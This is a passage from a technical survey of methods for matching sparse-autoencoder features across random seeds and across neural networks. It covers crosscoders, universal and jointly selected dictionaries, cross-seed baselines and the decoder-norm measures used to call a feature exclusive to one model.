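| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
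| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

Every group scores above its shuffled baseline, but the baseline is higher for smaller groups, so the raw scores of 0.83 for emotions and 0.59 for time exaggerate the difference between them. RSA is much lower than SVCCA in every row. Unlike RSA, SVCCA lets each space be stretched and mixed before the comparison, so the models seem to agree on which directions a topic occupies but much less on the distances between its features. This supports a weak form of the claim that features are arranged alike.

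The filters limit the claim further, because a score of 0.70 describes only the features that passed. They can also raise the score considerably. In a comparison of two SAEs for the same tiny story-writing model, dropping features for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while dropping features for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. The 70–90% of features that the filters usually discard may have no counterpart in the other model, or the other model may represent the same things and its SAE failed to find them. One SAE per model is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

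### Two dictionaries for one model

One way to find out how much SAEs miss is to train two on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

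The Hungarian algorithm matched the features twice, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this criterion, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared about 30%.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. It almost never occurs by chance in 768 dimensions, the width of Pythia-160M, where two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.04 in magnitude. The exact threshold is also less important because the cosines formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of poor ones. Switching to nearest-partner pairing hardly changed the shared fraction.

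The share of unmatched features falls only slowly as more SAEs are trained. With nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve suggests that some features would remain unmatched however many seeds were added. Many of the unmatched features are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its assigned partner in a second SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to represent something else. A researcher who relied on the second SAE alone could wrongly conclude that the model has no such feature.

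The amount of disagreement depends on how one trains the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with more features active at a time, and more overlap with longer training. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They report a consistency of 0.80 for SAEs that keep the K largest entries of the code (TopK SAEs) on language-model activations, and argue that researchers should treat consistency as a standard test of an SAE. Their score is the average cosine, ignoring sign, under the best one-to-one pairing of decoder vectors:

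consistency = (1/n) Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ₘ₍ᵢ₎)|

where m(i) is the partner of feature i. This can't be set directly against the 42%, which is the share of features above a threshold. An average of 0.80 would be possible with only a third of the features above 0.7, if those had a cosine of 1 and the rest were just under the threshold.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. If each activation is an exact combination of at most k features, no two such combinations give the same activation, and the data are varied enough, then the dictionary is unique apart from the order and scale of its features. In a synthetic test with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered the features with a score of 0.97, against 0.63 for standard SAEs, which use a sparsity penalty. On real language models, however, Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed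 than standard SAEs did, so at least one of the theorem's conditions probably fails in practice.

### Why some features do not come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with different seeds. For each feature in one SAE they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7:

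p = (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95

A feature counted as stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. The average p was about 0.75, with most features near 0 or 1. These results use nearest partners, but switching to the Hungarian algorithm gave almost the same set of matched features (98% overlap).

The type of SAE made a large difference at similar levels of sparsity:

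| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The most stable dictionary type is also the worst at reconstructing activations. Stability also varied by layer in another set of TopK runs on GPT-2, where 21.9% of features were unstable at layer 4 but only 3.1% at layer 10. More training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

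Unstable features matter little on average. The team removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, since unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and next-token prediction. Automatically generated descriptions suggest this is because unstable features more often respond to particular substrings, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, which more often described phrases and grammatical roles.

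This is only partly reassuring for safety purposes. A feature active on one prompt in a million will have almost no effect on average loss, even if it is decisive for that prompt. Rare features also account for much of the disagreement. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for three small language models and found that the features responsible for the bottom 10% of total activation energy accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch between seeds.

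Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable features result from an arbitrary choice of axes. Suppose one dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (2, 2, −1)/3. Each set consists of three perpendicular unit vectors, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so none of them match under the 0.7 criterion.

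To test whether this can happen in training, the team built synthetic data with 80 features in general position in 32 dimensions and 20 more in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found roughly the same plane. This result also suggests which condition of Song's theorem fails. Any two directions in a plane that aren't parallel can be combined to give any point in it, so the same activation has many equally sparse descriptions.

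The evidence from GPT-2 is less direct. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of other SAEs nearly as well as for its own. These features spread over an effective 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (roughly 450 to 500), compared with about 80% for stable features. Finding the same 450-dimensional region is a much weaker result than finding the same plane, and it doesn't help locate any one feature within that region. The team say their mechanism need not explain every unstable feature.

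A control with a randomly initialized GPT-2 shows that stability still reflects something about the model. In that control, the share of stable features collapsed across a wide range of cosine thresholds, although an automatic interpreter could still describe many of the features convincingly. A plausible description is therefore poor evidence that a feature is real, and recurrence across seeds is better.

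### Partial matches and matches that behave differently

One-to-one pairing cannot represent a feature that one dictionary splits into several. Suppose an SAE has a feature for family members, and another SAE has four separate features that together cover the same tokens, each with a quarter of the activation energy. Suvorikova and colleagues measure similarity as

s(i, j) = mean(aᵢbⱼ) / √(mean(aᵢ²) · mean(bⱼ²))

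which is like a correlation but without subtracting the averages. They show that a piece with a fraction q of the original feature's energy has a similarity of √q to it. Each of the four pieces therefore scores only 0.5, and with a threshold of 0.7 the family feature would look as if it had no counterpart at all.

Their alternative is optimal transport. Each feature gets a weight proportional to its average squared activation. The method then moves the weight from one dictionary's features to the other's with the lowest total penalty, where moves between dissimilar features are penalized more. A feature's weight can be split among several partners. For example, two SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories each had a feature active on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about family, 98.75% of the first feature's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's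 weight. The first feature is therefore almost entirely contained in the second, but not the reverse, which a simple list of pairs would not show.

Two features can match closely in direction and still be active on different inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the cosine between two features' decoder vectors is independent of how similar their activity is. Two features can add the same direction on entirely different tokens, or be active together on every token and add perpendicular directions.

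Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have similar effects in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs per setting and paired their features by decoder cosine, using the Hungarian algorithm. Li then removed a feature from the model's activations, separately removed its partner, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the change from removing the first feature. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners, so the matches were much better than random pairings.

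A formula for the error at the edited layer explains why so many fail:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder vectors, ρ is the similarity of the two features' activity, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. If both features are equally strong and c and ρ are both 0.9, the error is 0.38 and the pair fails. If c is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 whatever ρ and r are. Li's test concerns the final output, but this layer formula mispredicted its result for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting. A feature that barely meets the 0.7 criterion for being shared is therefore unlikely to be a good substitute for its partner in an intervention.

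Li trained these SAEs on only 4,000 images, and in one setting an average of 552 features were active at once, which is a lot for a sparse code. The pass rates may well differ for large SAEs on language models.

### The cross-seed baseline

A mismatch between two models is evidence of a difference only if it is larger than the mismatch between two SAEs for the same model. For example, suppose a model is compared with an exact copy, using a new seed for the copy's SAE. If the average reappearance rate is 0.75, as in the GPT-2 experiment, a quarter of the features would have no match.

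Ognev and colleagues trained separate SAEs for Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 models with around a billion parameters each, then matched each feature to the most correlated feature in each of the other models.

| Comparison | Median best correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Individual activation entries, different models | 0.14 |
| SAE features, different models | 0.45 |
| SAE features, same model with a different seed | 0.77 |

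A perfect copy would score about 0.77 on this test, so the fair comparison for the 0.45 is 0.77 rather than 1. The substantial remaining gap suggests that the models, or at least the layers compared, differ. However, the baseline comes from a single pair of seeds on Qwen3, so its exact value is uncertain.

The baseline also has to come from SAEs of the same kind. When Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on Pythia-70m with different seeds, the average SVCCA between matching layers was 0.376, well below the 0.70 they found between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. This doesn't show that the two Gemma models are more alike, because both Pythia SAEs were trained on the same model. Those Pythia SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens. Evaluation text seems to matter less. Suvorikova and colleagues found 2.6% more disagreement between seeds on stories about family than on stories about animals in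 their smallest model, and no clear difference in three larger ones.

For a single feature, one can use the reappearance rate p directly. If n new SAEs are trained independently on an exact copy of the model, the chance that all of them miss the feature is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each SAE has a probability p = 0.3 of finding a feature that the model has, three independent SAEs will all miss it 34% of the time, so not finding the feature in a second model is very weak evidence that the models differ. With p = 0.95, all three would miss it only about 0.01% of the time, so not finding it would be strong evidence that the second model lacks the feature or represents it differently. This requires several SAEs for each model, which take a lot of compute to train, and published comparisons between models often use just one per model.

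The baseline can also be wrong in the other direction if the SAEs being compared share a seed. Two dictionaries that start from the same random directions may learn the same features more often than independent ones would. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them it used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. They suspect that the shared seed contributed to the good results of Balagansky and colleagues (2024), who matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose infer this from the training set-up and did not measure the size of the effect.

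Lan and colleagues also used Gemma Scope. The shared seed probably had little effect on their comparison of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, since the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions and unrelated axes. It is a bigger concern for their comparison of Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version, because the SAEs have the same shape and fine-tuning is likely to have left the axes mostly in place. The same concern would apply to comparisons of a model with most quantized copies of it.

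Using one seed for both models removes a source of random variation, which makes small differences between a model and its copy easier to notice. But a high match rate obtained this way can't be compared with a baseline from different seeds, and it is weak evidence that a feature would turn up in any SAE trained on either model.

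## Training one dictionary on several models at once

Separately trained dictionaries differ partly because of the training itself, since even two SAEs trained on the same model have many features without a counterpart. Joint training avoids this by learning a single list of features for all the models. Each model still has its own encoder and decoder vectors for, say, feature 17, because its activations have their own axes and width. But a single training run defines feature 17 for every model, so the features don't need to be matched afterwards. The random seed still affects which features are learned, but it no longer causes mismatches between models.

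### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, both to follow features through the layers of one model and to compare models. Let x_A and x_B be the activations of models A and B for the same token. The crosscoder adds up what the encoders E_A and E_B read from them to get one code c, and each decoder rebuilds its own model from that code:

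c = ReLU(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + b)

x̂_A = D_A c + b_A

x̂_B = D_B c + b_B

loss = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + α Σ cᵢ(‖d_A,i‖ + ‖d_B,i‖)

Here d_A,i is feature i's decoder vector for model A. The penalty multiplies a feature's activity by the lengths of its decoder vectors, so shrinking the activity and lengthening the vectors to compensate doesn't reduce the penalty. Each model's vector length adds to the penalty separately, so if a feature helps to reconstruct only model A, shrinking d_B,i towards zero lowers the loss. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths to judge which model a feature belongs to.

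A feature that both models have takes up one dictionary entry instead of two, but this saving requires more computation. In a test across the 18 layers of a single model, Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder made better use of each feature than separate SAEs did, but needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

### Universal sparse autoencoders

The universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) of Thasarathan and colleagues never adds encoders together. Each training step picks one model i at random, encodes a batch of its activations, and uses that code to rebuild the activations of every model j:

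c = TopK(E_i(x_i − b_i))

x̂_j = D_j c

loss = Σⱼ ‖x_j − x̂_j‖

TopK again keeps only the K largest entries. Only the chosen model's encoder and decoder change at that step, so the encoder has to produce codes that the other models' decoders can already use. This pulls the models towards a common list.

The two designs behave differently when one model has a feature the other lacks. Suppose both models have a feature for dates, and only B has one for sarcasm, active with strength 1 on half of the inputs and unrelated to anything in A's activations. A crosscoder can reconstruct both models' activations perfectly, because it reads the sarcasm feature from x_B. A USAE that starts from A has no information about sarcasm, so it minimizes its error by adding half the sarcasm direction every time, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every input.

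A USAE has to predict one model's activations from another's, so a feature lowers the error in every case only if each model's activations are enough on their own to determine when it is active. A crosscoder needs the activations of all its models to compute a code, and a feature that helps reconstruct two models' activations may get all its input from one of them. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that a crosscoder's individual encoders generally can't translate between models, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the crosscoder to interpret one model on its own.

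### Lining up tokens, scales and widths

Both designs need pairs of activations for the same piece of input. When the tokenizers differ, matching windows of text supply them, as in SharedSAE. The original version for two models, which Jiralerspong and Bricken describe in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), has these steps:

1. Skip whitespace and special tokens, and start a window in each model with its next token.
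2. If the two windows contain the same text, store each model's activation at the last token of its window and go back to step 1.
3. If they don't, add the next token to whichever window has the shorter text, and compare again.
4. If neither window can grow any further, keep the pairs found so far and drop the rest of the text.

For example, one tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", and another into "unhapp" and "iness". The first window starts as "un", which is shorter than "unhapp", so it grows to "unhappiness". The second window is then shorter, so it also grows to "unhappiness". The stored pair is the activation at "happiness" in one model and at "iness" in the other. A language model's activation can draw on all the preceding tokens, so the hope is that the last activation in each window represents the whole window.

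The method aligned 992 of 1,000 texts for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 for GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3-8B model that DeepSeek had trained further. Most failures were chats with emoji, curly quotation marks or other unusual characters. The dictionary is also never trained on special tokens, so it could miss a feature that is active mainly on the markers between chat turns.

For image models, the unit of comparison is the patch. Thasarathan and colleagues resampled DinoV2's grid of patches to match the 16-by-16-pixel patches of ViT and SigLIP. They also dropped the extra token that DinoV2 and ViT use to summarize the whole image, since SigLIP has none.

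Scale can differ even more than tokenization. In the four language models that Ognev and colleagues compared, typical activation lengths differ by a factor of around a thousand. With squared errors, the same relative error would count about a million times as much in one model as in another, and the dictionary would mostly serve the model with the largest numbers. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore standardize each model using the mean and standard deviation of 1,000 samples. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale each model so that its activations have a median length of

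√((d_A + d_B)/2)

where d_A and d_B are the widths, which gives about 59 for widths of 4,096 and 2,880. They also leave out of the loss any activation more than twice as long as the median in its batch, because some of Qwen's are ten times as long, especially on the first token.

The same method works for models of different widths. E_A has one column and D_A has one row for each dimension of A, and the code has the same length for every model.

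### What DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT have in common

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a USAE with 6,144 features on the final layers of three image models. DinoV2 had learned from unlabelled images, SigLIP from captioned images, and ViT from classifying ImageNet photographs. On held-out ImageNet images, the USAE explained 77% of the variance of DinoV2's activations, 61% of SigLIP's and 59% of ViT's. Separate SAEs for the three models explained about 80%, 70% and 70%.

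Codes from one model also explained some of the variance in the others, but much less. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) evaluated a USAE on the same three models and found that it explained an average of 61% of the variance within a model and 20% across models. Some of that gap is due to the method, since another joint dictionary reached 41% across models in the same test.

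To measure how universal each feature is, the USAE team counted co-fires, the patches on which a feature is active in all three models at once. Of the patches on which a feature was active in DinoV2, an average of 27% were co-fires, compared with 34% for SigLIP and 33% for ViT. For roughly the 100 most important features the share was 50–80%. They defined importance as

energy = ‖mean(cₖ) dₖ‖²

where cₖ is the activity of feature k and dₖ its decoder vector. The number of co-fires correlated with energy at 0.63 over all features, and at 0.89 among features with more than 1,000 co-fires. The team conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal.

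Part of this correlation comes from how the two measures are defined. A feature that is active on more patches has a higher average activity, and therefore more energy, and it has more chances to co-fire. If two features had the same share of co-fires, the more frequent one would still score higher on both importance and universality. The higher shares among the top 100 features are better evidence, because a share doesn't automatically grow with frequency.

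The team also trained a separate SAE on each model and paired its features one to one with the USAE's, using the cosine similarity of decoder vectors. The similarity exceeded 0.5 for 38% of features in ViT, 26% in DinoV2 and 23% in SigLIP, compared with 0% for random vectors with the same mean and variance. The team suggests that the overlap is low because universal training finds concepts that separate training may miss. That is possible, but random vectors are the wrong baseline for this claim. Two separate SAEs for one language model can share only 30–42% of their features by a stricter criterion, so a second SAE with a new seed might overlap with the first as little as the USAE does. Features with many co-fires matched the separate SAEs' features more closely. For the 1,000 features with the most co-fires, the average similarity was 0.65 in DinoV2, 0.52 in ViT and 0.40 in SigLIP.

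### Making the models select the same features

A USAE is trained only to produce codes that decode well, so two models can activate different features on the same input. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) found that 51% of a USAE's features were active in only one or two of three models. SPARC prevents this by selecting features jointly. Each model's encoder scores every feature, SPARC sums the scores across models, and the k features with the highest totals become active in all of them. Each model keeps its own activation strength for each selected feature. The loss includes the error in reconstructing each model's activations from its own code and, with weight λ, from every other model's code.

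Suppose k is 1, model A scores French at 3 and legal language at 2, and model B scores them at 1 and 5. The totals are 4 for French and 7 for legal language, so legal language becomes the active feature in both models, although A's scores alone would have selected French.

The main test used DINO and the image and text halves of CLIP, on captioned photographs. For each feature and model, the team collected the labels of the 50 images with the strongest activations. They then measured how far the label counts p and q of two models overlap:

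overlap = Σ min(p, q) / Σ max(p, q)

where the sums run over all labels.

| Selection of features | Models rebuilt from each other's codes | Average overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | Yes | 0.80 |
| Joint | No | 0.73 |
| Separate | Yes | 0.26 |
| Separate | No | 0.17 |
| USAE | Yes | 0.22 |

Most of the improvement comes from joint selection, which makes the score hard to interpret. A feature can be active only on images where joint selection picked it, so each model's 50 images come from the same pool, regardless of what its encoder would have selected alone.

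Ognev and colleagues tested this on language models with SharedSAE, their own variant of the method. It divides each model's scores by their overall length before adding them. Without this step, Gemma-3 alone had 93% of the say in which features were selected. SharedSAE also lets a single random model make the selection half of the time during training, so that each encoder learns to work alone. The team then counted how many of a feature's 50 strongest tokens were the same in all four models:

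| Dictionary | Models select together | Each model selects alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SharedSAE | 33.5 | 31.5 |
| SPARC | 34 | 0 |
| USAE | – | 28 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 13.5 |

These are medians over features. SPARC's drop to zero exaggerates the disagreement, because Gemma-3 on its own used only about a quarter of the dictionary, and a feature that one model never uses can't have tokens common to all four. Even so, the agreement under joint selection did not reveal this disagreement.

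Even when a feature tends to be active on the same tokens in four models, the full set of active features on a given token may differ between them. With SharedSAE, each model had 128 active features per token, and on average 59 of these were active in all four. Those 59 explained 73% of the variance, compared with 80% for all 128, so the features that differed between models mostly contributed little.

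### One direction for all models

Zhu and Luo object that USAE and SPARC align only the index of a feature. Feature 17, for example, has a different decoder vector in every model, so they argue that the concepts remain specific to each model and can't be reused in others. Their own gated-bottleneck dictionary has a single set of decoder vectors shared by all models.

A fixed random projection first brings each model's activations to 768 dimensions, giving a_i for model i. One encoder, the same for all models, turns a_i into a code z_i with at most 32 active features out of 6,144. A learned gate g, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, then divides the code between a shared decoder D and a private decoder P_i:

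a_i ≈ (g · z_i) D + ((1 − g) · z_i) P_i

The products with g are taken feature by feature. Training minimizes the error of the full reconstruction and the error of reconstructing from the shared part alone. It also pushes the gate values towards 0 or 1 and the models' shared codes towards each other.

For ViT, SigLIP and DinoV2, the full dictionary explained 60% of the variance, and the shared part alone explained 54%. Zhu and Luo compare the 54% with the cross-model scores of USAE (20%) and SPARC (41%), but it comes from a different test. It measures how well the shared part reconstructs a model's activations from that same model's activations, rather than from another model's.

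The models also may not use the shared entries in the same way. After the random projections, different models' activations for the same image point in unrelated directions, and using them to search for matching images worked no better than chance. If all three models had the same shared code for an image, D would turn it into a single vector. The single vector that best approximates three vectors at right angles to each other is their average, which accounts for a third of each one's squared length. The score of 54% is well above a third, which suggests that the models often rely on different entries of the shared dictionary.

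The retrieval results fit this reading. The task is to take one model's shared reconstruction of an image and find the same image among another model's reconstructions. The method was up to a hundred times better than chance, so the shared part contains some common information. But in a version with four models and 5,000 images, the right image came first only 3% of the time.

To test reuse, Zhu and Luo froze the encoder, the gate and the shared decoder, and trained only an input map and a private decoder for CLIP, a model the dictionary had not been trained on. The shared part explained about half of the variance. This suggests that a linear map can bring CLIP's activations into the shared space, although one can also add a model to a dictionary that aligns only indices.

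The objection seems partly right. A single decoder vector lets researchers compare reconstructions directly. However, models can represent the same concept along different directions, and steering them requires a separate decoder vector for each model. Sharing a vector also doesn't settle the harder problem of whether the same index stands for the same concept in each model.

### Does the training force the alignment?

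Training any joint dictionary pushes its features to look shared. The loss rewards codes that work for several models, and SPARC's selection rule makes features active together by definition. Agreement between the models could therefore come from the training objective rather than from a similarity in the models themselves.

Suppose a dictionary were trained on shuffled pairs, with each activation from model A matched to an unrelated one from model B. Joint selection would still activate the same features in both models on every pair. Cross-model reconstruction would fail on new data, however, because A's activations would not help predict B's. Successful cross-model reconstruction on held-out data is therefore evidence that the models share information, but joint activity may not be.

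SharedSAE does well on this test, with a code from one language model explaining on average 75% of the variance of another's activations on held-out text. This score is somewhat inflated, because the procedure rescales each code using a length computed from the target model's own activation. In an earlier, smaller experiment, using a fixed scale for each model instead reduced the score from 60% to 55%. In the same set of experiments, Ognev and colleagues removed the reward for cross-model reconstruction. Each model's reconstruction of its own activations hardly changed, but the cross-model score fell to 4% and the average overlap in strongest tokens fell from 20 to 10 out of 50. Much of the alignment therefore depends on training for it, even though both models contained the information.

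However, two models that contain common information may not represent the same concept. Suppose model A has a feature for French text, while model B only has one for accented letters. B's encoder can learn to use the accents to predict when A's feature is active. The two models then share an index in the dictionary, which does well on ordinary held-out text but would fail on French sentences without accents.

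Testing on a different kind of data can expose such shortcuts. Ognev and colleagues found nearly the same agreement on Wikipedia as on the educational web pages they had set aside for evaluation. Thasarathan and colleagues applied their ImageNet dictionary to close-up textures and celebrity faces. The variance explained for ViT fell from 59% on ImageNet to 46% on textures and 45% on faces, but the patterns of co-firing stayed similar.

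Dhimoila and colleagues separate two properties that these tests tend not to distinguish. Translation means that a code from one model rebuilds the other model's activation. Concept consistency means that both models produce the same code. With a large dictionary, either can hold without the other. Suppose model B's decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and its activation is (1, 1). Model A's encoder may activate the first two features at strength 1, while B's encoder activates only the third at strength 1.41. Both codes rebuild (1, 1), so the translation is perfect, but they have no feature in common. In the paper's experiments, training for one property didn't reliably produce the other.

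They also asked people to judge the matches. Participants saw the images that most strongly activated a feature in one domain, then picked the matching set from two candidates in another. For features that scored well on the team's alignment benchmark, the odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high as for features from dictionaries trained without an alignment objective, and 1.5 times as high as for poorly scoring features in the aligned dictionaries. So even within one jointly trained dictionary, features match much better at some indices than at others.

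### Interventions and randomized networks

Reconstruction and human judgement both concern when a feature is active. Steering tests whether the models also use it in the same way. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with directions that make Llama-3.1-8B sycophantic, evil or prone to making things up, which they had found without the crosscoder. To translate a direction v, they took the shared features whose Llama decoder vectors were closest to it, and averaged the same features' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by their similarity to v:

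v′ = Σ wᵢ d_Qwen,i / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = cos(v, d_Llama,i)

No single feature had a cosine above 0.38 with any of the three directions, so the crosscoder hadn't already learned any of them as a single feature. Adding the translated sycophancy direction to Qwen3-8B produced replies very similar to those of the steered Llama. This is good evidence that the dictionary as a whole aligns the two spaces. It is weaker evidence that individual features match, because an average over many features can be accurate even if several are mismatched.

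Ognev and colleagues compared individual features and found only partial agreement between models. They scored each labelled feature on how well it captures a pattern in the input and on its effect on the output. Across pairs of models, the scores correlated at 0.52 for inputs and 0.48 for outputs. The output correlation shows only that a feature with a strong effect in one model tends to have a strong effect in another, not that the effect is the same. In more direct tests, steering with the same feature moved all four models towards the same concept, but features that detect particular tokens didn't work for steering in any of them. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't establish that shared features are causally equivalent.

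When one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, the two mostly keep the same axes, so a simpler check is to compare each feature's two decoder vectors directly. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. For nearly all shared features, the two decoder vectors pointed in almost the same direction, but for a few thousand, their correlation was very low or negative. The team suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate. Some of these features could equally each combine two different concepts under one index.

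Adding a new model to a finished dictionary is another partial control, because the existing features can't change to fit the new model. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on three models, froze it, and fitted only an encoder and decoder for a fourth. The fourth model's reconstructions were about 98% as good as those of its own SAE, and its features agreed with those of the other models as well as they did after joint training. But the new encoder still learned to follow the existing features, so the shortcut through accented letters remains possible.

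A control with randomized networks is missing. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) included such a control when it used an image model to align different people's brain scans in a common space, though not with a sparse dictionary. Retrieval was 46.2% accurate with a trained image model, 6.6% with a randomly initialized one, and 1.0% when the pairs of images and scans were shuffled.

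Lan's team compared trained and randomized language models using separate SAEs, but no one seems to have published the same comparison with a jointly trained sparse dictionary. The measured sharing between a trained model and a random one would probably be well above zero, because a random network's activations still carry information about the current token. A joint dictionary could therefore find a "shared" feature for apostrophes. Features would count as learned in common only if two trained models shared them much more strongly than a trained and a random model do.

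## Finding features that only one of two models has

Features exclusive to one model are an obvious place to look for what a model gained or lost when someone changed it. Researchers infer whether a crosscoder feature is exclusive or shared from the lengths of its two decoder vectors, but this inference is often wrong.

### The decoder norm share

Model A's decoder norm share of a feature is A's fraction of the total length of the two decoder vectors:

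R_A = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A share near 1 suggests that only A has the feature, a share near 0 that only B has it, and a share near 0.5 that both do.

The raw share depends on how long each model's activations are, which in turn can depend on width. Suppose A has 4,096 numbers per activation, B has 2,880, and a typical number has size 1 in both. A typical activation then has length √4096 = 64 in A and √2880 = 53.7 in B. To correct for this, one divides each decoder length by the typical activation length m of its model:

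R′_A = (‖d_A‖/m_A) / (‖d_A‖/m_A + ‖d_B‖/m_B)

The table shows the results of both formulas for a feature that makes up a tenth of a typical activation's length in each model, and for one that is nearly absent from B.

| Feature | Length in A | Length in B | Raw share | Corrected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | 6.4 | 5.37 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Exclusive to A | 6.4 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

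The correction matters more in the middle of the range than at the ends. Jiralerspong and Bricken get much the same effect by rescaling the activations before training. Models of equal width can also need a correction. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat-tuned version and found that the whole distribution of shares shifted towards the chat model because its activations were longer.

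Their measure is a variant that divides by the longer vector instead of the sum:

Δ = ½ ((‖d_B‖ − ‖d_A‖) / max(‖d_A‖, ‖d_B‖) + 1)

It also runs from 0 (only A) to 1 (only B), but the values in between differ. If A's vector is half as long as B's, B's share is 0.67 while Δ is 0.75.

Cut-offs vary even more. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) calls a feature exclusive if its share is above 0.95, so the other model's vector can be at most 5% as long. Minder's team require a Δ of at least 0.9, which allows the other vector to be up to 20% as long. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) sets the limit at 0.7, which allows up to 60%. Counts of exclusive features from different studies are therefore not comparable.

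### How shared features come to look exclusive

The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty on each feature's activity times its decoder length. This penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model, and Minder and colleagues identified two ways this happens.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a decoder vector that the model needs. Suppose a feature has an activity of 1 and a concept contributes a length s to a model's activation. If α is the weight of the penalty, the best decoder length d minimizes

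(s − d)² + αd

The solution is d = s − α/2, or zero if s is smaller than α/2. If α is 0.8 and the concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's, the decoder lengths are 0.6 and 0. The chat model's share is then 1, even though the base model has the concept at 40% of the chat model's strength. The base model's 0.4 becomes part of its reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the dictionary represents one concept twice. A single shared feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty when its activity is 1. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same tokens also add 1 + 1 = 2, and they reconstruct the activations equally well. Because the loss is the same either way, training may settle on the pair. Minder's team found such pairs, with decoder vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.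 A combination of several other features can also replace the base-only feature, which is harder to detect.

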